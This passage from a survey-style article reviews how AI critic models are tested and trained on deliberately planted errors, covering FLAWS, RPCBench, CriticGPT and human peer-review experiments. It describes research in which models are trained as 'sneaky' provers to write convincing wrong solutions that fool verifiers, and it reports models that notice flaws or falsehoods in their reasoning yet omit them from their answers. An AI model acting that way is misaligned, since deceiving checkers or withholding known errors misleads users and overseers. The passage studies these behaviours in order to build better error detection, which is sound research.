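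A fresh copy of the model first checks that the edit introduces an error and doesn't merely point out an existing weakness. Next, the model predicts whether a model reviewing the paper would find the error more than about 20% of the time, and the pipeline discards the error if so. Because models sometimes misquote the original passage, a program replaces it only after finding a close match in the paper's source file. Another copy of the model lists every passage the edit has made false, including passages the edit didn't change. Finally, a copy told only that someone has broken a claim searches the edited paper, and the pipeline drops any error that copy finds.

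| Stage | Errors left, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Errors left, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Written | 4,025 | 9,154 |
| Judged to be real errors | 4,008 | 9,105 |
| Judged hard enough | 3,373 | 1,722 |
| Original passage located | 2,971 | 1,358 |
| Missed by a copy of the writing model | 1,560 | 632 |
| Edited paper compiles to a PDF | 1,287 | 468 |
| One error chosen for each paper | 448 | 265 |

After filtering, 713 cases remain. The filters mostly removed trivial mathematical errors, direct contradictions, obviously unworkable methods and violations of well-known principles. Filtering for difficulty also changes the mix of errors. GPT-5 wrote 2,186 valid errors in how a method was implemented, but only 96 of them passed its own check for difficulty. Errors in a paper's assumptions make up about half of the final benchmark.

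The last filter discarded every error that a copy of GPT-5 found, but GPT-5 later found 30.9% of the remaining errors that it had written itself. The filter gave the model only one attempt, so some errors survived by chance. It also used a stricter rule than the final test for counting an error as found.

For the test itself, a critic reads the PDF and returns up to ten passages, beginning with the most serious error. A program compares each passage with those on record, using

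similarity = 1 − (word changes needed to turn one passage into the other) ÷ (words in the longer passage)

and it also compares groups of sentences, so that a short quotation can match part of a long passage. The critic has found the error if any similarity exceeds 0.5, or if a model acting as judge matches the passages. This procedure agreed with human annotators in 246 of the 253 cases on which the annotators agreed with each other.

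The scores below show how often each critic found the error within its first guess, its first three and all ten:

| Critic | First guess | First three | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% |

GPT-5 and DeepSeek typically listed nine passages, while the other three models listed four or five. Much of their lead when all ten guesses are counted comes from these longer lists. On the first guess, GPT-5 and Grok 4 scored almost the same.

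A critic gets credit for quoting the right passage, even if it is wrong about the flaw there. In the bidding example, the record includes the sentences that report the 30% figure, because the edit undermines them. A critic could get credit by quoting one of these sentences for an unrelated reason. Grok 4 got credit on that paper for quoting the altered formula in its sixth guess, although the model acting as judge had rejected the match.

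Other pipelines give the model more direction than *FLAWS* does. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes TROJAN, a system that starts from a correct proof and its marking scheme. The researchers decide how many marks the proof should lose on each criterion, and the model writes errors to match, then criticises its own work. The label therefore includes how much the errors matter. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) grades each error as subtle, clear or blatant. For each paper, a model makes three flawed copies, each with one error in the mathematics, one in the numbers, one in the citations and one general error. The researchers keep a clean copy for counting false alarms. The grades are comparable only within one type of error, so a subtle citation error may be easier to find than a clear mathematical one.

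### Training a model to write errors that pass

A prompted model has no reason to improve at planting errors. Researchers can give it one by rewarding it when a critic misses them.

The idea goes back to work at OpenAI by Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, which had a different aim: getting models to write solutions that people can check easily. They trained one model, the prover, to write solutions to school mathematics problems in two roles. It earned a reward for correct, convincing solutions in the helpful role and for wrong, convincing ones in the "sneaky" role. A much smaller model, the verifier, judged how convincing each solution was. In each round, they retrained the verifier on solutions from earlier rounds, then trained the prover against it.

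Sneaky solutions from early rounds often had several obvious mistakes, while those from later rounds had subtler ones, such as a sentence wrongly turned into an equation. When GPT-4 rated small portions of each solution, the average rating rose over the rounds but the lowest stayed very low, which suggests that the flaw had shrunk to one place in otherwise sound work. People working under a time limit also became worse at judging these solutions, though Kirchner and colleagues warn that this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. They suggested using the sneaky prover to supply flaws for training critics. McAleese and colleagues used human contractors, whose bugs differed from those models make themselves, and also proposed training models to insert bugs.

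The researchers know that the sneaky prover's solution is wrong because its final answer is wrong, but nobody has recorded where the mistake is. They could use such solutions to train a critic to detect bad ones, but they could not check whether the critic identified the right step.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SPC*, fixed the flaw's location by having their "sneaky generator" rewrite a single step of a correct solution. A critic then judges that step, gaining a point for catching the error and losing one for missing it. The generator gets the opposite reward.

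To check whether the rewritten step was wrong, Chen and colleagues had a model finish the solution many times from the original step and many times from the rewritten one. They counted the rewritten step as an error only if the model reached the right answer at least 75% of the time from the original and never from the rewritten one. This requires no human labels, but it measures whether a step keeps the model from reaching the right answer, which is slightly different from whether the step is false. The test can discard a false step because the model recovers from it, or label a true but unhelpful step an error because it leads the model into a dead end.

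The critic's accuracy on human-labelled solutions rose from 70.8% to 77.7%, but the gain depended on keeping the generator and critic evenly matched. After one round of training, the new generator fooled the new critic only 13.2% of the time, and training on data from that pairing lowered the critic's accuracy from 76.8% to 72.0%. The same generator fooled the original critic 32.5% of the time, and data from that pairing produced the best result.

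Even a trained generator rarely writes some kinds of error. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) describes one that learned to plant subtle mistakes in probability problems, such as taking a plain average where the problem needs a weighted one. The critic trained against it still missed some errors, and the researchers suspect the generator struggled to write errors about when a theorem applies. Missing conditions were also among the hardest flaws for critics in the tests of database questions.

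Research on repairing code shows most clearly what can go wrong. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, trained one model at Meta both to plant bugs and to fix them. With *s* the share of attempts that fix a bug, the reward for planting it is

- −1 if the bug fails automatic checks,
- −0.8 if *s* is 0 or 1,
- 1 − 1.8*s* otherwise.

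The reward favours bugs that are hard but possible to fix. A bug that the model fixes one time in ten gets 0.82, and one that it fixes half the time gets 0.1. When simply told to plant a bug, the model made superficial changes to single lines. Better bugs came from telling it to delete whole pieces of code, or to undo old changes from the project's history, and then to make the program run again. Wei and colleagues also reused failed repairs as new bugs, which are close to natural flaws because the model made them while trying to write correct code.

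Choi and colleagues used a similar reward and found that the bugs became less realistic, since tests can confirm that a program is broken but not that anyone would break it that way. As training went on, the model kept getting better at fixing its own bugs, while its repairs of human-written bugs improved at first and then got worse. Choi and colleagues then collected 900 realistic bugs, gave the model a bonus for planting bugs that resembled them, and mixed some of them into its repair practice. These changes raised the average share of bugs fixed by 7 percentage points over plain self-play, with gains on both human and model errors.

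Neither group trained a critic, and both gave the repairing model test results that a reader of an essay would never have. But the drift comes from rewarding difficulty alone, so it could equally affect a model that plants flaws in essays. It is also fairly easy to collect 900 realistic bugs in code.

### Is it really an error, and the only new one?

However researchers produce a flaw, they have to check that the edited text is worse than the original. For code, a test that passed before the edit should fail afterwards, but for prose, a reader has to judge whether the text got worse.

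The automatic checks have been lenient. The model that checked errors for *FLAWS* rejected fewer than 1% of them. Xi and colleagues had people check a sample of the errors that survived the whole pipeline. These checkers judged 53 of Gemini's 59 errors and 57 of GPT-5's 59 to be valid. The rest restated the original paper's assumptions or pointed out its existing limitations.

Nguyen and colleagues also required their checking model to cite evidence elsewhere in the paper that contradicted the edit. Even so, when a person examined 40 of the planted errors, 33 were clearly valid, five were ambiguous, and two were not errors. The annotator saw the planting model's explanation and the contradicting evidence, which probably made it easier to agree that something was wrong. If about a tenth of a benchmark's planted flaws aren't real flaws, a perfect critic would score about 90%, and a difference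 of two or three points between good critics may mean very little.

The edit should also introduce no flaw besides the recorded one. Otherwise a critic that reports the unrecorded flaw gets no credit or is marked as raising a false alarm. Suppose a researcher reverses the inference about Ardley in the essay on free buses, but the last paragraph still refers to "our argument that free fares brought Ardley its new riders". The essay no longer contains that argument, so it now has two errors. *FLAWS* handles this by recording every passage that an edit makes false. OpenAI's contractors wrote a separate description of each bug they planted, and raters judged whether a critique had caught each one.

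Wei and colleagues developed a stricter check for bugs spread over several files. They restore each changed file in turn and rerun the tests. If no failing test then passes, that file contributes nothing to the bug, and they reject the whole edit. Researchers could check an essay similarly by restoring each changed sentence in turn and asking whether the flaw has become less serious. A change that makes no difference is unnecessary and may hide another mistake.

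### Does the text still hold together?

Careless editing can leave marks unrelated to the reasoning. In Nguyen and colleagues' set, some edits replaced only part of a number, so that 5 × 10⁻⁶ became "5 × 10⁻¹² 10⁻⁶". A critic can catch this as a misprint without understanding what the number measures.

Revising the rest of the text to match an edit removes such marks, but it can also remove the flaw. Suppose a researcher weakens the essay's premise from "every town that dropped its fares gained riders" to "most towns that dropped their fares gained riders". The conclusion that Ardley gained riders no longer follows. If the researcher then changes the conclusion to "Ardley probably gained riders", the argument is weaker but no longer invalid. For the flaw to remain, at least one step has to still depend on what the edit removed.

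### Do style or length give it away?

A planted flaw may read differently from the text around it, so a critic could learn to look for signs of editing. Its score would then be a poor measure of its ability to find natural flaws. Choi and colleagues used a model that measures code similarity and found that bugs from the same source strongly resembled one another. Kirchner and colleagues suspected the same problem when they tried a different reward. Their helpful and sneaky solutions seemed to develop distinct styles that let the verifier tell them apart without learning what makes a solution correct.

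Some of these cues are easy to remove. Wei and colleagues delete a project's change history before the repairing model sees it, because the history would show what the bug had changed. *Peer Pressure* (2026) describes a model that plants flaws in code to train a reviewer. The model is told to plant exactly one flaw and to avoid names or comments that would reveal it.

Length can make a critic too trusting or too suspicious. In *FormalRewardBench* (2026), a test for models that judge proofs written in a computer-checkable language, some of the wrong proofs are deliberately long and sophisticated, to test whether the judge favors longer proofs. In OpenAI's training data, the tampered answers averaged 396 tokens and the unmodified ones 313. Contractors may have preferred to tamper with longer answers because they offer more places to hide a bug. But a critic trained on both kinds of answer could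 learn to be more suspicious of long ones.

To test for giveaways, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained classifiers, which they call discriminators, on pairs of good and bad code to predict whether someone had tampered with a piece of code. The classifiers gave only a probability and did not have to point to a bug. They ranged from very small models to ones the size of GPT-4. The small ones did poorly, and accuracy rose smoothly with size.

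The small classifiers did poorly, which is good evidence that the planted bugs had no crude giveaway, such as odd formatting, since a small model could have learned to spot one. The larger classifiers may have succeeded because they understood the code well enough to see the bug, or because they picked up a faint trace of the contractors' style, and accuracy alone doesn't show which.

McAleese and colleagues also used the classifiers to test whether models can detect flaws that they leave out of their critiques, as the 2022 self-critique study had suggested. They looked at the 10% of cases in which the largest classifier was most confidently wrong. The critics still found the planted bug in about 54% of these cases, so the classifier's score was a poor guide to what a critic could find. The critics were therefore not relying only on the cues the classifier used.

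A sharper test would include harmless edits by the same people who planted the bugs. OpenAI's training data included unmodified answers, but no contractor had edited those, so any trace of editing would still indicate a bug. In *Peer Pressure*, the planting model sometimes has to make a change that introduces no weakness, under the same rules it follows when planting one. A reviewer that reacts only to signs of editing will raise false alarms on these harmless changes, as it would on Dycke and Gurevych's neutral edits.

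## Scoring what the critic finds

A critic rarely describes a planted flaw in the words of the person who planted it. The record for the bus essay might read, "The paragraph infers that Ardley dropped its fares from the fact that it gained riders." A critic that writes "other things could explain Ardley's new riders" has found this flaw without naming it, but one that writes "the evidence about Ardley is thin" has picked the right paragraph and missed the mistake. Strict and lenient graders can sort such comments into hits and misses differently, and so give the same critic very different scores.

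### Matching comments to the record

In OpenAI's studies, people matched the critic's comments to the planted errors. This gets slow when a critic returns fifty comments on a paper with ten planted errors, because someone may have to compare every comment with every error. Most recent benchmarks therefore ask another language model whether a comment and a recorded flaw describe the same mistake.

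Nguyen and colleagues use two filters. A program first checks that the passage quoted in the comment contains the altered text, allowing for small differences. A model then rates from 1 to 5 how well the comment's explanation fits the recorded error, and a rating of 3 or more counts as a hit. Together, the filters prevent a critic from getting credit merely for quoting the right passage, as it could under *FLAWS*. But they also reject a comment that explains the mistake correctly but quotes a different sentence. This could easily happen in the bus essay if the critic quoted the last paragraph, where the Ardley argument comes up again.

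The judging model also makes mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash Preview both to write the planted errors and to judge the matches, so a critic that explains an error the way Gemini would may get credit more easily. Recchia and colleagues worry that their judge, one of Anthropic's Claude models, favoured certain styles of explanation, and several of the critics they tested were also Claude models. Litvak had an AI agent build the scoring method, and the early versions matched comments to errors too crudely. Litvak revised the method several times but only spot-checked the results.

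The best measurement of how far to trust such judges comes from *RPCBench*, the set of recommendation requests with flawed premises. Three models score each response, and the benchmark combines their scores by vote or by averaging. Two graduate students scored 500 of the responses by the same rules. They agreed with the models 95.2% of the time on whether a response had detected a flaw, 88.2% on how well it had located the flaw, and 71.4% on how well it had handled the flaw. An automatic judge is therefore fairly reliable on detection and less so on location and handling. These were short responses to short requests, and agreement would probably be lower for comments on a forty-page paper.

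Small judging errors add up when a critic makes many comments. If the judge wrongly accepts one irrelevant comment in a hundred, a critic that misses the one planted flaw in a text has about a 5% chance of undeserved credit with five comments and about a 40% chance with fifty. Requiring the critic to quote the altered passage lowers the risk, because most irrelevant comments quote something else.

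### Right verdict, wrong error

Recchia and colleagues built *FindTheFlaws* to distinguish detection from identification. They assembled five datasets of questions with long worked answers, some correct and some flawed, and had experts record what was wrong with the flawed ones. For testing, they kept only the items whose questions the experts found unambiguous.

| Dataset | What the critic reads | Where the text and its flaws come from | Items used |
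|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | Answers to medical exam questions chosen to trip models up | Models made the mistakes themselves, and clinicians annotated them | 222 |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Step-by-step solutions to very hard science questions | Experts wrote the flawed solutions | 382 |
| Modified TheoremQA | Step-by-step solutions to problems that need a theorem | A model wrote the correct and the flawed versions | 190 |
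| Python650 | Arguments that a program is right or wrong | Models wrote the arguments, and experts annotated them | 1,266 |
| CELS | Answers on US law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language | Models wrote the answers, and experts marked every sentence | 372 (4,022 sentences) |

The collection mixes planted and natural flaws. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that the planted ones are somewhat artificial and may differ from the errors of a model trying to deceive.

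A critic has two tasks. In the match task, it labels a solution as correct or flawed. In the error-grading task, which uses only flawed solutions, a judging model compares the critic's description of the error with the expert's. For the science and theorem problems, the critic must find the first error, since a wrong step usually makes later steps wrong too. For the CELS answers, it judges each sentence.

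The match scores are F1 scores with "correct" as the positive class, so a critic that called every solution correct would score 0.67 on the GPQA set, where half the solutions are flawed. The best model's 0.80 on that set is therefore less impressive than it looks. The error-grading score of 69% is a better measure of what the model can do.

Models also rank differently on the two tasks. On the GPQA set, GPT-4o distinguished correct from flawed solutions about as well as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini but identified the error less often, so the three would have looked like equally good critics on verdicts alone. In OpenAI's 2022 work, too, models could tell that an answer was poor before they could explain why. Recchia and colleagues tested only models released in 2024 or 2025, so the scores are out of date, but nothing suggests that newer models no longer need separate scores for the two tasks.

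For comparison, Recchia and colleagues put experts, or something standing in for experts, through the error-grading task:

| Material | Best model | Baseline | What the baseline is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical answers | 80% | 34% | One clinician |
| Hard science solutions | 69% | 79% | The model o3, shown the correct solution too |
| Theorem solutions | 87% | 91% | The model o3, shown the correct solution too |
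| Arguments about programs | 77% | 60% | Human programmers |
| Arguments with the right verdict and a wrong reason | 40% | 26% | Human programmers |
| Legal answers | 82% | 59% | Expert annotators |
| Lojban answers | 87% | 87% | One expert |
| Surgical answers | 82% | 85% | Majority vote of three clinicians |

The clinician's 34% is how often one clinician, working alone, gave a description that matched a ground truth several other clinicians had helped to create. Some of the shortfall is disagreement between doctors, so the figure does not mean that doctors miss two-thirds of medical errors. A majority vote of three clinicians did far better on the surgical answers, but they also had the easier job of judging one sentence at a time.

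The baselines for the science and theorem problems show how uncertain the recorded flaws can be. Recchia and colleagues gave o3 both the correct solution and the flawed one and asked it to describe the first error. On the science problems, it agreed with the people who had written the solutions about 79% of the time. They differed on the rest because the model was wrong, the location was debatable, or the judge failed to match two descriptions of the same error. A critic that scores 69% without seeing the correct solution is therefore closer to the practical ceiling of about 79% than to 100%.

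Scores were lowest on arguments that reach the right verdict about a program for a wrong reason. Recchia and colleagues examined the common failures and found that both models and annotators overlooked subtle errors in these arguments. When a conclusion is wrong, the reader can tell that an earlier step must be wrong too. Many planted flaws don't provide this clue, since a researcher can break a step in an essay without changing a conclusion that most readers already accept.

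### Seventy-one errors and 512 comments

Litvak's test of AI reviewers shows how much a recall score leaves out, however good the matching.

Litvak took ten open-access papers in experimental psychology and listed 62 kinds of error, from faulty statistics to measures that do not capture what they are meant to. Litvak used this list to plant 100 errors, ten in each paper, some by altering a clause and others by deleting one. Litvak then ran the papers through eleven systems: nine configurations of general-purpose models and two commercial reviewing tools, Refine.ink and Reviewer3.

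| System | Errors caught, of 100 | Comments made | Errors caught per 100 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 60 | 421 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59 | 310 | 19 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | 19 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 56 | 278 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | 52 | 227 | 23 |
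| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | 21 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 | 200 | 18 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | 24 |

The systems that caught more errors generally made more comments. The top system averaged 51 comments per paper. Reviewer3 averaged about 12 and caught the fewest errors, but it caught the most errors per comment. This yield doesn't measure precision, because nobody checked whether the other comments were valid. Litvak found that general-purpose models produce illogical or invented objections to papers, but did not count them. The 441 or so comments from the top system that matched no error could be mostly fair criticism or mostly noise.

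With high reasoning, GPT-5.5 caught five more errors than without it and made 192 fewer comments, so comment volume alone does not explain the scores. But a sample of 100 errors is small. If the errors are independent, a score of 71 is compatible with a true rate of about 61% to 79%, so the order of systems with close scores means little. Litvak also did not check all 100 errors by hand, and a few may not be real errors.

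The seven errors that no system caught were all deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement about preregistration (a public record of the planned analysis, made before the data are collected) and the assurance that the paper reported every measure and every excluded participant. Without these, readers cannot rule out that the researchers tried several analyses and published the one that gave the result they wanted. The edited paper has no false sentence for a critic to quote, so a critic has to know what a paper of this kind should contain. Litvak cites an earlier test in which models did badly at identifying deleted passages even when given both the original and the edited document.

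Omissions are harder to score than mistakes because a critic can catch them by checking every paper for the same items. A critic that objected whenever a paper lacked a preregistration statement would have caught this error, but it would also have objected to many legitimate papers. Whether it is a good critic depends on how often it raises false alarms, which the test did not measure.

The systems missed different errors, so combining them helped. The general-purpose models together caught 91 of the 100 errors, and adding the commercial tools raised this to 93. Refine.ink added the most to what the best single model caught, at roughly $50 a paper, compared with 30 cents for GPT-5.5. The pool had the highest recall, but the eleven systems in the table made 3,641 comments, or 364 a paper including duplicates, which is more than any author or editor would read.

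Litvak compares the result with one that Nguyen and colleagues had just published, in which their best system caught 71.6% of the planted errors, almost exactly Litvak's figure. The agreement is partly luck, because Nguyen and colleagues drew their papers from eight fields, including genomics and pure mathematics, and their best system used GPT-5.5 to read passage by passage. GPT-5.5 caught 59.8% when it reviewed the whole paper at once. Reviewer3, the only commercial tool in both tests, came near the bottom each time, with 26.5% and 30%. Pooling six models gave Nguyen and colleagues 83.3%, so both tests suggest that no single model finds everything the others do.

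Test results differ on which errors are hard to catch. In Nguyen and colleagues' benchmark, the best system caught 85% of errors in experiments but only 47% of small changes to formulas, such as a flipped sign. The results differ partly because the experimental errors in that benchmark were incorrect statements, while Litvak's hardest errors were omissions.

Nguyen and colleagues did not measure precision either, but they report evidence that bears on it. They ran their systems on papers that two leading machine-learning conferences had accepted or rejected, without planting any flaws. They used citations, awards and reviewers' scores to define a weaker and a stronger group. GPT-5.5 made about 22 comments on each weaker paper and about 16 on each stronger one, and ranking a randomly chosen weak and strong paper by number of comments gave the right order 83% of the time. But because the critic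 raised so many objections even to strong papers, an objection alone cannot count as detecting a flaw.

They also put their system online, using Claude Opus 4.6, and collected votes on its comments. Users liked 407 and disliked 283. A model sorted the disliked comments by probable reason, classing 109 as false alarms, 49 as trivial, 43 as unreasonable demands for detail, and 63 as correct points that the author had apparently dismissed. By that count, about one in six of the comments that drew a vote was a false alarm. But the votes covered only 2.5% of the 27,587 comments, and people who vote on criticism of a paper are unlikely to be typical or neutral.

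### Running the critic on the clean twin

Experts could check all 512 comments, at great expense. Running the critic on the clean twin is cheaper.

*RPCBench* pairs sound requests with flawed ones and supplies a little evidence with each, such as a shopper's past purchases and a catalogue. In one pair, the sound request mentions a book and names its publisher correctly. The flawed request is the same except that it names the wrong publisher, which the catalogue contradicts. In another pair, a shopper choosing between two weight benches needs one that holds at least 500 pounds. The flawed version leaves out the figure, so the choice no longer has a definite answer.

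Eleven models answered both versions of 400 such requests, which gave 4,400 pairs of answers. Nobody told them to look for flaws.

| | Objected to the sound request | Accepted the sound request |
|---|---|---|
| **Objected to the flawed request** | 18 | 2,158 |
| **Accepted the flawed request** | 6 | 2,218 |

The models caught 2,176 of the flawed requests, or 49.45%, and objected to 24 of the sound versions, or 0.55%. They rarely objected to sound requests, so the 49% didn't come from objecting to everything. They missed over half the flaws and had plenty of room to object more.

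Much of the shortfall comes from requests that leave out a necessary detail. On the full benchmark of 4,623 flawed requests, models noticed 10% of these, compared with 77% of requests that asked for something the evidence could not settle. Omissions were the hardest flaws to notice, as in Litvak's papers.

A critic of essays is unlikely to match a false-alarm rate as low as 0.55%. Models wrote each sound request in the benchmark so that the evidence fully supported it, and a different model removed the poor ones. An essay's clean twin, by contrast, keeps all the natural flaws of the original. The eleven models were also acting as shopping assistants, a role that gave them no reason to look for faults. When Lin and colleagues told models that a database question might contain errors, the models rejected 17% of the sound questions.

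Twins still help with essays if the scoring focuses on the passage that changed. Suppose a critic writes "the evidence about Ardley is thin" about the flawed essay, and a lenient judge gives it credit. If the critic makes the same complaint about the original essay, where the inference runs the right way, the complaint cannot be about the reversed inference, and the researcher can withdraw the credit. This comparison corrects some of the judge's mistakes but requires one more run of the critic. Critics vary from run to run, so one pair proves little, but the variation averages out over several hundred pairs.

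### Flaws that a model finds and leaves out

A model's written reasoning can mention a flaw that its answer leaves out, as DeepSeek-R1's did with the yarn problem. *RPCBench* measures how often this happens in seven models that expose their reasoning. The reasoning mentioned the flawed premise in about 79% of 31,172 responses, and the final answer did in about 58%. The answers left out 27% of the flaws mentioned in the reasoning. For requests with missing information they left out 73%, so models may do badly on omissions partly because they don't report the ones they detect. In these cases the reasoning often identified the missing detail, and the model then chose for the user anyway.

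The phrasing of a request can have the same effect on a larger scale. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 300 false statements from 21 subject areas, presenting each statement in two ways. The models nearly always corrected a statement when it appeared alone. The second version placed the statement inside a routine task, with some background, a required output format and an instruction that discouraged unrequested comments.

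| Model | Corrected the statement alone | Corrected it inside a task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 13.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0% | 17.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.3% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.0% | 52.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7% | 79.7% |

Models let between 19% and 90% of the statements they had corrected in isolation pass when the same statements appeared inside a task. The models that did worst in the task had scored nearly as well as the others on the isolated statements, so a test of knowledge would not have predicted the drop.

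Two features of the design make the rates look worse than they would in everyday use. Telling a model to avoid unrequested comments comes close to telling it not to correct errors, so a model that stays silent is arguably following instructions. The researchers could also try up to ten framings for each statement, and the median number of tries before a model went along with the falsehood ranged from one to four. A single ordinary request would presumably suppress fewer corrections.

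Chen and colleagues argue that the models register the error even when they don't correct it. In Qwen3.5-9B, the internal representation of the false statement was almost identical whether or not the model went on to correct it. A measure of how improbable the words were to the model was also almost identical. This is limited evidence, because the words were the same in both conditions and a model might represent them alike without representing them as false. An intervention gives better evidence. The researchers computed the average difference between the model's internal state before a correction and before compliance. When they added this difference while the model wrote its answer, the rate of correction inside tasks rose from zero to 58.2%. Since the adjustment was the same for every statement and contained no facts about any of them, the knowledge needed to correct them must already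 have been in the model.

As with PCBench, a score measures the critic and its instructions together. A critic told to make three comments on style is restricted in much the same way as these models, and if it doesn't mention a reversed inference, that is poor evidence that it missed one. Users see only the answer, so the answer is the right thing to score. By also scoring the reasoning, the developer can learn whether to train the critic to find more flaws or to report the ones it finds.

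### When flaws are rare

Flaws are far more common in most tests of critics than in the texts a critic will review in use. *RPCBench* pairs every flawed request with a sound one, half the GPQA solutions are flawed, and each of Litvak's papers had ten errors. The proportion of flawed texts strongly affects how often a critic is right when it reports a flaw.

Take a critic with 70% recall that raises a false alarm on 10% of sound texts. If a share *p* of all the texts are flawed, the share of its alarms that are right is

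0.7*p* ÷ (0.7*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*))

where the first term counts flawed texts that it flags and the second counts sound texts that it flags. In a batch of 1,000 texts this gives:

| Share of texts that are flawed | Flawed texts flagged | Sound texts flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in two | 350 | 50 | 87.5% |
| One in five | 140 | 80 | 64% |
| One in twenty | 35 | 95 | 27% |
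| One in a hundred | 7 | 99 | 7% |

The critic is the same in every row. Its alarms are usually right when half the texts are flawed, but nearly three in four are false when one text in twenty is flawed, because the critic then has many more sound texts to flag by mistake. Someone who has opened a dozen reports and found no flaw in nine of them may well stop reading, which makes the critic's recall useless.

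Better recall helps only a little. A critic that caught all fifty flawed texts in the third row, with the same false-alarm rate, would be right in 34% of its alarms. Halving the false-alarm rate while leaving recall at 70% would raise that to 42%. To get back to 87.5%, the critic would have to flag no more than about one sound text in 190, or 0.53%, which is close to the rate in *RPCBench*. A critic with the *RPCBench* averages, which misses half of all flaws, would be right in about 83% of its alarms when one text in twenty is flawed. It would also miss 25 of the fifty flawed texts, while the critic with 70% recall would miss 15. Which critic is better depends on how much harm a missed flaw does compared with the time people spend checking false alarms.

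Nearly every long essay contains some mistake, but users mostly want to hear about the mistakes that matter, and those are rarer. The same arithmetic applies within a single text. In a proof of forty steps with one bad step, a critic that judges each step with 70% recall and 10% false alarms will flag on average 0.7 bad steps and 3.9 sound ones, so only about 15% of the steps it flags will be bad. Nearly all recall figures in this field are per planted error, while false-alarm figures, when reported, are per text. Combining the two without checking their units gives a precision that does not describe any actual critic.

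### How many planted errors people catch

To judge whether a critic that finds 70% of planted errors is mediocre, we need to know how many people find. Medical journals tested their own reviewers with planted errors long before critic models existed.

For *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), *Annals of Emergency Medicine* invented a manuscript with ten major and thirteen minor errors and sent it to 262 of its reviewers. The manuscript described a trial in which intravenous propranolol supposedly relieved the pain of acute migraine. According to a later summary in *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers*, 68% of the reviewers did not realise that the results failed to support the conclusions. AI reviewers also missed this kind of flaw when Dycke and Gurevych planted it.

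The BMJ experiment, in which Schroter and colleagues tested 607 reviewers, has the more useful numbers because every reviewer was sent the same three papers. Each was a real paper with nine major and five minor errors of method inserted. Between 418 and 522 reviewers took part for each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the failings of peer review. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or between 29% and 33%. Unaided readers in OpenAI's summary experiment found 27% of the planted flaws, with much easier texts and no time limit.

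Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, meaning that the trial had not assigned patients to treatments in a properly random way. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection pointed it out, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't recommend rejection. Finding an error and rejecting the paper were therefore correlated, but far from perfectly. Reviewers were especially poor at noticing problems with the context of a study.

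Journals use two or three reviewers, but reviewers tend to notice the same errors, as the results for randomisation show. Three reviewers who each found a random 30% of the errors would together find about 66%, but this overlap makes the real figure lower. Schroter and colleagues trained one group of reviewers in person and gave another a self-teaching package, and both had only small effects. Cochrane, which compiles reviews of medical evidence, looked at ten studies of such training and concluded that it may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

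Current models catch a larger share of planted errors than these reviewers did, but the comparison is rough. The errors, fields and papers differed, and the models returned dozens of comments on each paper, while a human reviewer writes a handful and is expected to pick the ones that matter. The journals counted only the errors that reviewers found, much as Litvak did for models, so neither set of results includes false alarms.

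Human and AI reviewers also look for different things. Nguyen and colleagues compared the comments of human reviewers and three AI systems on 70 conference papers. Humans wrote 39% of the comments overall but 80% of those about the paper as a whole, such as whether its idea was new. AI systems wrote most of the comments on particular claims, experiments and formulas. A planted error is nearly always in a particular passage, so tests built from planted errors favour the kind of comment that already comes mostly from AI systems.

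## Training a critic on planted flaws

Developers can also use the record of a planted flaw to judge which of two critiques is better, then train a critic on thousands of these comparisons. OpenAI built CriticGPT this way in 2024. The models are long out of date, but OpenAI described its method in unusual detail, and later researchers have tested or replaced some of the steps.

### The CriticGPT recipe

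The training followed the RLHF procedure that OpenAI used for ChatGPT, with critiques in place of answers. McAleese and colleagues start from an answer in which a contractor has planted a bug. Then:

1. Models write several critiques of the answer.
2. The contractor who planted the bug compares four critiques side by side, three from models and one made from the contractor's own description of the bug.
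3. A reward model learns to predict how people rank the critiques overall.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the critic until its critiques earn high predicted rankings.
5. When someone uses the critic, a search procedure generates many critiques of the same answer and picks one.

In step 2, the contractor rates each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it points out the planted bug, whether it misses any clear and severe problem, and whether it includes a nitpick or a problem that isn't real. Contractors also judge how concise each critique is and how good it is compared with the others. They tended to rate their own critique higher than other people did, though they occasionally preferred a model's.

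CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same pretrained model, and CriticGPT's later training used less computing power. But McAleese and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much pretraining to catch as many planted bugs as CriticGPT did before the search step. This rough extrapolation applies only to bugs like those CriticGPT was trained on.

### What the known bug adds

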